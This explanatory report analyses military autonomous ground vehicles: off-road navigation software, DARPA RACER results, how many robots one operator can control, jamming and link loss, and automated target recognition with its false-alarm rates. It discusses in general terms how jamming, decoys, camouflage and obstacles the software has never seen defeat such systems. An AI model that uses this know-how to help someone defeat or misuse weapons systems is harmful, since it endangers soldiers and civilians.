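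Next, the software must work out where the vehicle is. Satellite signals are weak and easy to jam, so the software compares each lidar scan with the one before. If a tree was ten meters ahead and is now nine, the truck has moved one meter. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks movement between scans. The combined position estimate updates about 200 times a second. The designers did not use wheel turns to measure distance because wheels slip at speed.

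This method needs no satellites, but each estimate builds on the last, so small errors add up. The truck can correct them with an earlier map or a satellite fix. Rana and colleagues have a fallback for jamming, which matches the ground around the truck to aerial photographs. Jamming therefore does little harm to the driving, since a vehicle can avoid a tree without knowing where it is on a map. It does more harm to the mission, because a robot scout whose position has drifted by 50 meters will report its targets about 50 meters off.

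The third layer is a map of what the vehicle can cross. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) divides a 100-by-100-meter square around the vehicle into cells 40 cm wide, and gives each cell a maximum speed and a penalty for crossing it. Its network learns the penalties from about four hours of recorded human driving. Training adjusts them until the path with the lowest total penalty resembles the one the human took. The network also learns to predict ground that the vehicle's sensors can't observe yet. In the recordings, the vehicle usually got a better view of a hidden spot a few seconds later, and training uses that later view to correct the prediction.

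A planner then tries out possible paths on this map. In a simplified form of the TravSUITE rule, it gives each path a score:

score = sum of the cell costs along the path + K × distance still left to the goal

AlphaTruck's planner simulates 600 two-second paths up to 50 times a second. Paths with lower scores are better, and the planner rejects any that exceed a cell's speed limit. The number K sets how much rough ground the vehicle will cross to take a shortcut. At 36 km/h, the vehicle covers only 20 meters in two seconds, so a separate planner has to choose the overall route. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes one that sends waypoints to the Army Research Laboratory's driving software. In the paper's field tests, the vehicle went no faster than about 7 km/h.

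A vehicle keeps moving in the time a steering or braking command takes to reach its wheels. The AlphaTruck team got much better tracking once the software allowed for this delay. Below about 14 km/h, a simple geometric model predicts the truck's movement well enough. Above that, the tires slide, and a model learned from driving data does better.

The last step is knowing when to slow down or stop. TravSUITE treats the cost of a cell as a range of possible values, and its cautious mode plans for the high ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, a patch of tall grass has a cost of 1 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it hides a rock and the cost is 50. The average is 5.9, so the grass looks better than a detour with a certain cost of 10. But the average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 25.5, and a planner that uses this figure takes the detour. In the tests, the ordinary version planned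 a path through a group of traffic cones, which had not appeared in its training data, while the cautious version went around them. The software becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it is barely moving. This keeps the vehicle from freezing in place, but it also makes a stuck vehicle take more risks.

AlphaTruck also has an emergency stop that cuts motor power the moment the radio link drops. This is sensible on a test field, but in combat an enemy could halt every vehicle in range by jamming the link, so a military robot needs some other response to losing it.

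### Why open country is harder than a road or the air

Driving off road is harder to automate than flying above the treetops, where there is little to hit, or driving on a road, which has lane markings, detailed maps and a surface built for cars. Without those aids, off-road software has to assess every meter of ground.

Tall grass is the classic problem because it can look like a solid object to a lidar. If the software treats it as one, the vehicle makes needless detours, but if the software treats all grass as harmless, the vehicle will eventually drive into a ditch. The software in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) could not tell high grass from trees or rocks and took poor routes as a result. Ditches are difficult to detect even without grass, because a sensor close to the ground measures the far side of the gap. Software that is too sensitive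 to ditches brakes for ones that aren't there, a problem common enough that *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) uses these false alarms as a measure of performance.

A vehicle's sensors can't see the ground behind a hill. *RoadRunner* (2024) found that near a summit, neither of the two systems it compared had enough data to estimate the ground beyond reliably. DARPA's approach is to have the software make an educated guess, much as drivers don't brake at every crest because the road usually continues. This works well in peacetime but is less reliable where someone may have dug a trench behind the crest.

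Mud and water look much the same whether shallow or deep. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020) lists soft soil, bendable vegetation, and the depth and flow of water among the things that simulators reproduced poorly, so developers can't do all their training in simulation. Weather also affects the vehicle's hardware. Direct sun blinded AlphaTruck's camera, and heat slowed its processor until navigation failed. On one outing, heat shut down the onboard network router, which cut the communication link.

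An enemy adds obstacles on purpose. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that a bombed-out vehicle is fairly easy to drive around, but that barbed wire was harder because the software had no category for it. He also expected maps to be out of date in combat and said the program would never have enough data to cover every terrain. A defender can exploit those gaps with obstacles that are new to the software, such as thin wire or a ditch under a camouflage net.

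### RACER

DARPA says it started RACER because earlier military vehicles averaged no more than 9 km/h in complex terrain. It wanted robots to keep up with tanks, which Stuart Young said average about 28 km/h cross-country. The goal was to average 18 km/h with at most one intervention every 2 km in the first phase, and 29 km/h with at most one every 10 km in the second.

Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) each received the same two-ton Polaris off-road vehicle with the same sensors and computers, so differences in results came mainly from the software. The teams met for field experiments about every six months, on courses they had no data from. The table gives the three experiments with the most detailed public figures.

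| Experiment | Ground | Autonomous runs | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2022 | Mojave Desert, California | Over 40, about 3 km each | Just under 32 km/h |
| 3, March 2023 | Mojave Desert, California | Over 55, 6 to 18 km each | About 40 km/h |
| 4, late 2023 | Scrub, ditches and creeks in Texas | Over 30, 5 to 16 km each | 48 km/h |

In the first experiment, the main difficulty was telling harmful obstacles from harmless ones at speed, according to *US DARPA RACER Teams Expand To A Second Course*. A year later, the vehicles drove with nobody aboard for the first time, while a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours. The average speed was therefore 16 km/h, which is more useful for planning a march than the top speed of 40 km/h. This average is slightly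 below the first-phase goal and just over half the pace of a tank.

The Texas experiment is the best evidence from the program. The teams had no earlier data from the area and had not practiced there before the official courses began. The vehicles performed as well at night as by day. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) also describes the first test drive of a 12-ton tracked vehicle, built on the Textron chassis that the Army used in its robotic combat vehicle experiments. It covered over 48 km, but it followed a set route, which tests the controls and not the software's ability to choose a path.

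Later results include fewer numbers. JPL (2024) announced its own speed and distance records from the fifth experiment without saying what they were. In November 2025, soldiers who play the enemy at the Army's training center in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise against live opponents. Stuart Young argued that a robot can go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory in place of human scouts. He also said that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

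DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain in the final demonstrations "without human intervention." It doesn't say how many runs it attempted, how long they were or how many failed, so outsiders can't tell from this whether the software met the goal of one intervention per 10 km.

### Contracts and experiments since RACER

University teams do count interventions, and the results are discouraging. Triest and colleagues sent a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a 1.4 km course with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. Four versions of the software averaged 16 to 19 km/h and needed between one and four interventions each. The paper reports 80 percent fewer navigation errors, but that figure is based on a few events on one short course.

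*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure. A vehicle that plans only on its local map will drive into a dead end that points toward the goal. The researchers used satellite images to train software to judge, from the vehicle's camera alone, which directions tend to avoid dead ends. Over five courses totaling about 1.5 km, interventions fell from 16 to 2 and total time from 504 seconds to 326. The software has no memory, so the vehicle can't return to a promising opening once it is out of view.

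The best of these results is about one intervention per kilometer, but that rate probably understates RACER's performance. The researchers deliberately chose difficult courses, and Sivaprakasam and colleagues also counted an intervention when the vehicle took a route from which it would have to double back. A robot with enough time could double back without help.

Seeing the ground seems to limit these vehicles more than steering does. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size military buggy drove itself close to the point of rolling over. But it had a terrain model made in advance, satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm, and a safety driver on board. AlphaTruck, which had to measure the ground as it went, reached its limit at about 36 km/h because driving faster smeared the lidar scans and left too little time to react.

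The US Army has begun buying self-driving kits for its light infantry trucks. John (2025) reports in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* that the Army paid Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI about $15.5 million in total to fit the kits, which soldiers would evaluate in May 2026. Overland AI grew out of the University of Washington's RACER work. Col. Ken Bernier, the Army's project manager, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Breaking Defense that the effort would let the Army assess how reliable commercial autonomy is, which suggests the Army didn't yet know.

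In June 2026 the Marine Corps moved from prototypes to production with a contract worth nearly $20 million for autonomous ground vehicles. The vehicles are for ground-based air defense units (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). The Pentagon also planned a joint demonstration of ground robots in North Dakota that October (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

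The largest figures come from vendors. Ceder (2026), in *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, reports that Forterra's driving system is on more than 200 vehicles in active service, and a company spokesperson said that Forterra had completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine. If so, the vehicles are useful under fire. But neither number measures how far the vehicles drove themselves or how often a person took over.

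### Why a unit needs better reliability than a vehicle

If interventions occur at random, on average once every L kilometers, the chance that a vehicle covers d kilometers without one is e^(−d/L), where e is about 2.718. The following example uses invented round numbers, although one intervention per 10 km happens to match RACER's second-phase goal.

For a move of 20 km, this gives:

| Average distance between interventions | One vehicle finishes unaided | All four finish unaided |
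|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 14% | 0.03% |
| 100 km | 82% | 45% |

Four vehicles drive 80 km between them, so they have four times as many chances to need help as one vehicle does. For a 90 percent chance that every vehicle finishes unaided, L has to be about 190 km for one vehicle, 760 km for four and 3,800 km for 20. A vehicle that performs well in a demonstration can therefore still be too unreliable for a large unit.

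A vehicle that needs an intervention may still finish the move, though. At one intervention per 10 km, the four vehicles need help eight times on average. If each stop takes five minutes and the other vehicles wait, a one-hour move takes an hour and 40 minutes. That may be tolerable for a supply run at night, but it is much worse for an attack timed to follow an artillery barrage, or where a soldier has to walk up to a robot to free it. A commander who needs three vehicles can also send four. At one intervention per 100 km, the chance that at least three of them finish unaided is 85 percent.

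A spare vehicle helps only if the vehicles fail independently, and often they won't, because they run the same software, cross the same ground and drive through the same dust. *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024) describes experiments with several ground robots in which a safety driver took over roughly five times per robot. The most common cause was a curb approached from above, which the software had trouble distinguishing from a gentle slope.

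In the extreme case, whatever stops one vehicle stops them all. At one intervention per 100 km, the chance that all four finish unaided then rises from 45 to 82 percent, but the chance that none does also rises, from about 0.1 to 18 percent, and having a spare no longer helps. An enemy who learns which kind of ditch the software misses will try to stop all four vehicles this way. The unit can guard against this by having the first robot that gets stuck warn the others, or by mixing vehicles with different software.

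The average also doesn't show where vehicles need help. A vehicle might drive 50 km over dry grassland without help and then need it three times at one creek. Defenders often place their positions behind creeks, so a unit should expect more frequent interventions near the enemy than on average.

### How far the first assumption holds

The first assumption, that vehicles can drive themselves across country, holds for a single light vehicle on dry natural ground. RACER's vehicles drove themselves through desert and Texas scrub, by day and at night, and averaged about 16 km/h in the one experiment with a reported distance and time. The assumption is less certain in snow, where the evidence is a 1.4 km course on which every version of the software needed help. For 12-ton vehicles, the public record contains a long drive on a set route and a mine-clearing demonstration, but no figures on how reliably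 they choose their own route.

It is unproven that a whole formation can drive itself off road. No public test has measured how often a group of vehicles finishes a long move without help, or how well they cope with deep mud, heavy smoke and obstacles placed by an opponent who knows their weaknesses. The software is good enough for a commander to send a cheap scout ahead and accept that it may not arrive. A commander whose plan needs 20 robots across a valley by dawn should still assign people to get them there.

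## How many machines can one soldier control, and what if the link is cut?

In its trials of large combat robots, the US Army has used almost one crewed vehicle per robot. In a DARPA experiment with small, cheap robots, one person commanded 174. Much of the difference comes from how long a machine can operate without human control, which also determines how much an enemy gains by cutting the link.

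### What the Army's trials found

In July 2024 a cavalry platoon from Fort Hood, Texas, took four RCVs on reconnaissance and security missions, with soldiers operating them from two control vehicles. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that two control vehicles were too few. Brig. Gen. Chad Chalfont, who ran the Army's armor school, said the platoon needed a third to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks. The soldiers also had to find better ways to talk among themselves while reporting to their company commander. In September the unit went to the Army's training center in the California desert with three control vehicles for its four RCVs.

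Chalfont's explanation suggests that steering was only part of the problem. The people in a control vehicle also have to follow radio traffic and tell their commander what the robots have seen, and someone has to drive and protect the vehicle. The two exercises took place in different settings, so they don't measure how much the third vehicle helped.

Smaller robots have needed just as many people. Col. Scott Shaw, who worked on future infantry and armor equipment at Fort Moore, told Lacdan that the Army in some cases had "two Soldiers to one robot." The robotics platoon there fits that description. Young and Winstead write that a soldier who steered a robot dog could also fly a small drone, but only when the dog was not in use.

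Organization charts omit some of the people a robot needs. Military Times reported that a safety observer followed every uncrewed vehicle during trials at Fort Hood. An army would not use these observers in combat, but a test that includes them can't show how the unit would cope without them.

### Estimating the limit

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual estimate:

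fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on the robot. Suppose a robot can manage alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention. In those four minutes the operator can attend to four other robots, so the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can control, is five. If contact with the enemy cuts the neglect time to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 1.5.

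Experiments have produced similarly small numbers. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, of 2.30 for robots that could plan their own actions and 1.66 for those that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots leveled off at about eight, though the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task. One person can supervise more machines when the work is peaceful and the machines mostly fly themselves. In preliminary studies for *FleetScape* (2026), each inspection drone needed its pilot's help about once every 263 seconds. Each period of manual control lasted about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to grasp the situation. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

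The formula is optimistic because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times." The table shows the effect of overlapping requests on one operator with five robots, using the same invented numbers but letting both times vary at random around their averages.

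| | Quiet | In contact |
|---|---|---|
| Average neglect time | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Average interaction time | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Fan-out by the formula | 5 | 1.5 |
| Robots waiting for help at any moment | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average wait before help starts | 1 minute 15 seconds | 3 minutes 30 seconds |

So even in quiet conditions, one of the five robots is usually waiting for the operator. In contact, the operator works without a break while three or four robots sit idle under fire. Real combat could be worse than the figures in the table, since in an ambush all the robots need help at once. An army that staffs its control vehicles only for a march will therefore have too few operators in combat. The cavalry's ratio of three control vehicles to four robots may be about right for an attack, though it seems excessive for a march.

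### How one person commanded 174 robots

OFFSET, a DARPA program on swarms of small air and ground robots for fighting in cities, ended in November 2021 with an experiment at a training town on Fort Campbell. In one of the two teams, Taranta and colleagues' from the defense company Northrop Grumman, one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. Defense Mirror's *DARPA's OFFSET Project* puts the two teams' combined fleet at more than 300 machines.

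This worked mainly because the operator gave orders to groups. The operator chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the place to carry it out, but didn't steer any robots. The software broke the tactic into simpler actions for each robot, and algorithms turned those actions into movement. Each group therefore counts as one machine in the formula. To use invented numbers again, with a fan-out of five and groups of 30, one person can command 150 robots.

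This depends on robots that don't need the operator to coordinate them. Taranta and colleagues explain that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, and faster if they have to cooperate closely. In their example, two vehicles push a box by its corners, and the operator keeps switching between them to hold it straight. Having one armed robot fire while another crosses the street is more like pushing the box than controlling independent robots, unless software handles the timing.

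The robots were also cheap. The ground vehicles were about the size of a backpack, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the other team accepted less capable machines to afford a bigger swarm. Neglect time depends on what performance is acceptable, and losing a cheap robot can be acceptable. A commander can ignore a small rover stuck on a curb, but he will probably send someone to help a stuck RCV that cost $3 million.

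Even so, the job was demanding. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of the people who commanded the other team's swarm. It often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders still completed their missions, as Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Such brief overload is tolerable in an exercise but would be more dangerous in combat, because it would tend to come during the minutes that decide the fight.

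OFFSET therefore shows that one person can direct expendable machines in a large search of a town, but it provides much less evidence about whether one person can control a platoon of armed vehicles in combat.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

DARPA's experiment at Fort Knox in October 2026 falls between these cases, with one operator and four self-driving vehicles large enough to carry weapons and drones. DARPA said the vehicles "worked as a team" as they searched rolling country for enemy forces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The vehicles detected and tracked simulated threats, and engaged them only with the operator's approval.

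*美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a US Defense Department test that began with a satellite image of a simulated threat. The operator sent the team of vehicles to investigate. The lead vehicle found the possible target and carried a drone that could inspect it or deliver a munition.

One operator for four full-size vehicles is a far better ratio than the cavalry achieved. But three of the vehicles waited while the first one searched, and a parked robot needs almost no attention. The experiment was also a proof of concept against simulated threats, so the operator never had four vehicles under fire at once. Moving one robot at a time is a sensible way for a small crew to control several, and infantry often advance this way, but it slows the group. DARPA planned further tests for December 2026 to learn what soldiers think of the system.

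The gain comes from giving a vehicle a task instead of steering it. In another example, a soldier-led trial at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, engineers and paratroopers ran 15 missions with two Overland AI vehicles, using software to plan the missions and change them along the way (Overland AI, 2025). This is the manufacturer's account, and two vehicles are too few to test the upper limit on how many one soldier can control.

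### One controller for every robot

The Army's other answer is a common controller. Shaw told Lacdan that the Army "absolutely" wants soldiers to control several robots, in the air and on the ground, with the same device. Today a soldier may need one tablet for a drone and another for a ground robot, with different menus and maps. If the drone finds a machine gun, he has to copy the gun's position from one screen to the other. A shared device would remove that step and shorten training. Col. Kevin Bradley, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said in the same article that common control and software would become the focus once the basic RCVs existed.

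The Army canceled the RCV but kept working on shared control. In August 2026, Project Sandhills 2.0 put drones, semi-autonomous vehicles and defenses against enemy drones under one system for planning and command, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*. This is a step toward giving a soldier one device to control them all, but a company that sells a robot with its own controller has little reason to give that controller up unless the Army insists.

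A better controller shortens the interaction time, which helps most when the robots can work alone for long periods. In the invented example, cutting the interaction time from one minute to 30 seconds raises the fan-out from five to nine in quiet conditions, but only from 1.5 to two in contact. A software fault or the loss of the controller could also disable every robot in the squad, so the unit needs a spare and a way to hand the robots over to someone else.

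### What travels over the link

A remotely driven robot sends video to its operator and receives steering commands in return, and both transmissions take time. If they add up to half a second, a robot moving at 10 meters per second travels 5 meters between filming a ditch and receiving the command to brake, not counting the operator's reaction time. Operators compensate by driving slowly, which makes the robot easier to hit. Even when jamming doesn't cut the link, it lengthens the delay because the radios have to resend lost data.

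Video also takes up a lot of bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. If four robots each sent three video feeds at 4 megabits per second (invented figures), the network would have to carry 48 megabits per second on top of the company's other traffic. Steering commands need only a tiny fraction of that. A radio under jamming can switch to a slower signal that is easier to pick out of the noise, so commands may still get through after the video has become useless, but they don't help much if the operator can't see where the robot is going.

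Terrain can block the link even without enemy interference. The radio frequencies that carry the most data travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill, a wood or a row of houses can block the signal to a robot close to the ground. Robots are most useful behind such obstacles because soldiers can't see there. Young and Winstead list the short range of ground robots among the main problems their platoon met.

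A robot that leads an attack moves away from its operator and toward the enemy, which favors the jammer. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 2 km behind the robot and a jammer of equal power is 200 meters in front of it. The jamming then reaches the robot 100 times stronger than the commands. Military radios can reject much of this noise, for example by changing frequency many times a second or listening in only one direction, and encryption keeps the enemy from giving the robot orders. But as the robot advances, the jamming these defenses must overcome grows stronger relative to the commands.

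An enemy can also locate anyone who transmits. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction of a signal, and the two lines cross at the transmitter. The enemy will find the robot first because it sends continuous video. The operator transmits less, but steering requires a steady stream of commands, and an enemy with drones or artillery would much rather hit the control vehicle. This weakens the case for robots more than jamming does, because a soldier who has stayed behind for safety may reveal his position by using the robot. He is far less exposed if the robot needs only one short order every few minutes.

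### Ways to keep the link

Mesh radios let robots relay messages for one another, so a robot behind a building can reach its operator through a robot at the corner. Taranta and colleagues used such a network. The other OFFSET team's robots communicated through central access points, and two neighboring robots could not exchange messages unless both had a connection, which raised the risk of collision. In a mesh network, however, every relay repeats the message, which adds delay and uses up shared capacity, and one strong jammer can still jam the whole group.

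The Fort Moore platoon has tried using a drone to relay signals over terrain, and Young and Winstead would like an additional aircraft for this. The relay would extend the platoon's range, but the drone has to land for fresh batteries and needs an operator, so it would take up some of the soldiers that better autonomy was supposed to free.

A fiber-optic cable can replace the radio link. The robot unrolls the cable as it moves and sends clear video back through it, with no radio signal for an enemy to jam or trace. The cable suits a single robot making one trip along a simple route. Rubble or a passing vehicle can snap it. A robot that turns back may run over its own cable, and robots that cross paths can cut each other's cables.

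Satellites remove the need for a line of sight between robot and operator, and Ukrainian units use Starlink for their ground robots. The robot still needs a clear view of the sky, which it may lose under trees or between tall buildings. Satellites in high orbit, about 36,000 km up, add a total delay of roughly half a second to sending video to the operator and a command back to the robot, while satellites in low orbit add much less. The army also depends on whoever owns the satellites.

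These methods work better together, since terrain that blocks one often leaves another usable. None of them fully protects the link to a robot a few hundred meters from an enemy who wants to isolate it, so the robot has to manage without the link for a while. A vehicle that can drive safely for four minutes while its operator is busy elsewhere can probably also do so while it is being jammed, so progress on autonomy both increases the fan-out and protects against jamming. However, a jammed robot can't call its operator for help, while one whose operator is busy still can.

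### What to do when cut off

Someone has to decide in advance what a robot does when it loses contact. The simplest rule is to stop, as the small truck in the last section did. This is predictable, and a stopped robot won't run anyone over. But an enemy can then halt the robots by cutting the link, and the stopped robots may block the only lane through a minefield.

The robot can also drive back along the same route until the link returns. That ground was passable a few minutes ago, but the enemy has seen the route, and the robot may meet friendly vehicles coming the other way, with nobody able to warn either of them.

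The robot can also carry on with its task. A scout robot could drive to the next ridge, record what it sees, and return to report. A supply robot could finish its delivery. But the plan may change while the robot is out of contact. It might then drive into an area where friendly artillery is about to fire, or approach soldiers who don't expect it. A commander can limit this risk by setting a boundary the robot must not cross and a time when it must turn back.

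Unarmed robots should usually carry on within such limits, at least where they are unlikely to meet civilians or friendly troops, because stopping in view of the enemy achieves little. An armed robot can follow the same rule for driving, but it should hold its fire, because no one can tell it that the people ahead have surrendered or are on its own side. If an army keeps the rule that DARPA used at Fort Knox, jamming will stop every robot it cuts off from firing. A robot that can neither shoot nor report adds little to an attack, except by drawing enemy fire. The next section covers permission to fire in more detail.

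### Can the machines do without the link?

The second assumption was that the data links hold, or that the machines can work without them. Wallace and Mills's *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* describes a tabletop wargame that the RAND Corporation ran in 2020. In the game, set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, an infantry company with RCVs and drones attacked a concealed enemy company. In the first round, soldiers could control the robots only with a direct line of sight and no jamming, and each control vehicle could run just two. The players could not concentrate their robots against the enemy position. In the second round, the robots moved, found targets and fired by themselves, and always did what the players wanted.

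David Axe concluded in Forbes that remote-controlled vehicles were in some important ways worse than both crewed and fully autonomous ones, so an army should avoid them. Wallace and Mills, who worked on the Army's robotic vehicles, disagreed. They pointed out that the result was almost certain once one side had flawless machines, and argued that soldiers need years of practice with imperfect robots, just as the Army needed years after Vietnam to learn to fight well with night-vision equipment.

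They are right that the game reveals little about real autonomy, since the second round assumed it. The first round is more informative because its constraints, limited sight and jamming, come from physics and apply to any robot that needs steering. The argument for practice is also sound, but it supports buying enough robots to learn with, not building an army's attack plans around them yet.

Armies have started to test robots against electronic attack. In a trial by the United States, Britain and Australia, Australian scientists simulated attacks on the electronics, cameras and navigation of robotic vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*. Trevithick (2026) reports in *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* that the US Army had companies test in Morocco in October 2026 whether their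 machines could work independently on rough ground under electronic warfare. Neither account includes how many robots finished their tasks with the links down, which a commander would need to know.

It is reasonable to assume that robots can drive and scout over short distances without a constant link, because vehicles can already cover a few kilometers without help and report later. The assumption mostly fails for armed robots near the enemy, which still need a person to approve each shot and need that person most where the link is weakest. Until that changes, a commander should expect to lose contact with some of his robots during an attack, and should give them tasks that the soldiers behind them can finish if the link is cut.

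## How do automatic targeting systems work, and who decides to fire?

Software can pick out a tank in an open field and point a gun at it. It does worse when the tank sits under a net or in snow, and nobody has shown that it can tell whether a man with a rifle wants to surrender. In the US Army's trials with armed ground robots, a person decides whether to shoot. American policy doesn't require this for every weapon, though, and a person may approve a shot without checking it.

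### From a warm patch to a target

The Army's best-known attempt to automate a gunner's work was ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. When the Army presented the project to companies in early 2019, it wanted combat vehicles to find, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as a crew could by hand. After press reports described a killer robot, the Army reissued its notice to companies, adding that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons still applied.

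ATLAS followed the same steps as most systems for aided target recognition:

1. A sensor scans the area. On a combat vehicle this is usually a thermal camera, which shows warm engines and bodies against cooler ground.
2. The software detects an object, meaning that it marks a patch of the image that stands out from the background.
3. It classifies the object by comparing it with patterns from thousands of labeled pictures. The result is a set of scores, for example 80 percent for a tank and 15 percent for a truck.
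4. It tracks the object from one image to the next, so that a vehicle that disappears behind a tree and comes out again counts as one target.
5. It ranks the targets, perhaps with a tank that is aiming at the vehicle at the top and a parked truck at the bottom.
6. A person looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the target.

In the last step of ATLAS, the gunner had to judge whether the vehicle was hostile and then fire. But the software influences that judgment. A gunner with ten alerts and half a minute will look at the top of the list, so a poor ranking can do as much damage as a poor classification.

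Soldiers distinguish between detecting, recognizing and identifying a target. Detecting means noticing that something is there. Recognizing means telling its class, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identifying means telling its exact type, such as a Russian T-72 rather than an American Abrams. In the 1950s an Army scientist, John Johnson, measured how much detail human observers needed to succeed at each task half the time. In a digital image, his results correspond to about 2 pixels across the target's smaller side for detection, 8 for recognition and 13 for identification.

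If a vehicle is 2 meters high and each pixel of a camera covers 10 cm at 1 km (both figures are invented), the vehicle is 20 pixels high at 1 km and 2 pixels high at 10 km. By Johnson's rule, an observer can detect it at 10 km, recognize it at 2.5 km and identify it at about 1.5 km. Software doesn't follow these numbers exactly, but it needs detail too. A robot's first alert may therefore come long before anyone can know whose vehicle it is, and the commander then has to wait, move the robot closer or send a drone to look.

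### What armies use in 2026

The largest American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is used in headquarters to find possible targets in satellite and drone images. The Pentagon made it a permanent program with its own budget line in March 2026, according to CSIS. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) explains that Maven has mainly used computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI than the kind behind chatbots, and has only recently added general-purpose models.

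Ukrainian drones carry much smaller systems. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. The pilot chooses a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, the module keeps the drone flying toward the target. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise. This improvement is little evidence that software can choose targets, because following an object that a person has already picked is much easier than finding the right object in a landscape. According to CSIS, Ukrainian and Russian strike teams still have three to six people for a single drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

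Target recognition on American ground robots is still mostly in trials, like the one at Fort Knox. Steckler writes that the best detection software that fits on a small onboard computer performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory version, because a small drone can't carry or power a better computer. A ground vehicle of several tons can, but its sensors are close to the ground, where grass and walls hide most targets.

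### Why half the alerts can be wrong

Suppose software examines 1,000 objects on a battlefield. Twenty are enemy vehicles, and the other 980 are civilian cars, farm machines, rocks and friendly vehicles. The software finds 95 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the other objects. These numbers are invented, but a system that achieved them would be good.

It reports 19 of the 20 enemy vehicles. It also reports 2 percent of 980 other objects, which is about 20 false alarms. So about half its alerts are wrong, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it finds 95 percent of targets. The general rule is:

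share of alerts that are right = true alerts / (true alerts + false alarms)

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how rare the targets are. It would be 92 percent if 200 of the 1,000 objects were enemy vehicles, but only 9 percent if two were. The same software therefore works very well against a massed armored column but poorly when searching for the last few hidden tanks. The second case is more common in Ukraine, where both armies have learned to spread out and hide.

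A designer can reduce false alarms by having the software report only objects with a high score, but then it misses more real targets. The right setting depends on what follows the alert. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of battery if a drone flies over for a second look, but it may kill a family in a car if a gun fires.

Requiring two alerts before reporting anything would cut the 20 false alarms to fewer than one and still find 18 of the 20 vehicles, but only if the errors were independent. A rock that looks like a tank in one image usually looks like a tank in the next, so a look from another angle or with a different kind of sensor helps much more than a second look from the same camera.

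### Decoys, wrecks and snow

An enemy will try to change these rates. The table keeps the 20 enemy vehicles among 1,000 objects and changes one factor at a time, again with invented numbers. It assumes that the software flags decoys and wrecks at the same rate as real vehicles.

| Change | Real targets reported | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 20 of the other objects are decoys | 19 | 38 | 33% |
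| 60 of the other objects are decoys or wrecks | 19 | 75 | 20% |
| New terrain raises the false-alarm rate to 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Camouflage lowers the detection rate to 30% | 6 | 20 | 23% |

Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to fool enemy AI. Camouflage may be the worst of the problems in the table because a person can discard a false alarm, but nobody reviews the 14 vehicles that the software never reported.

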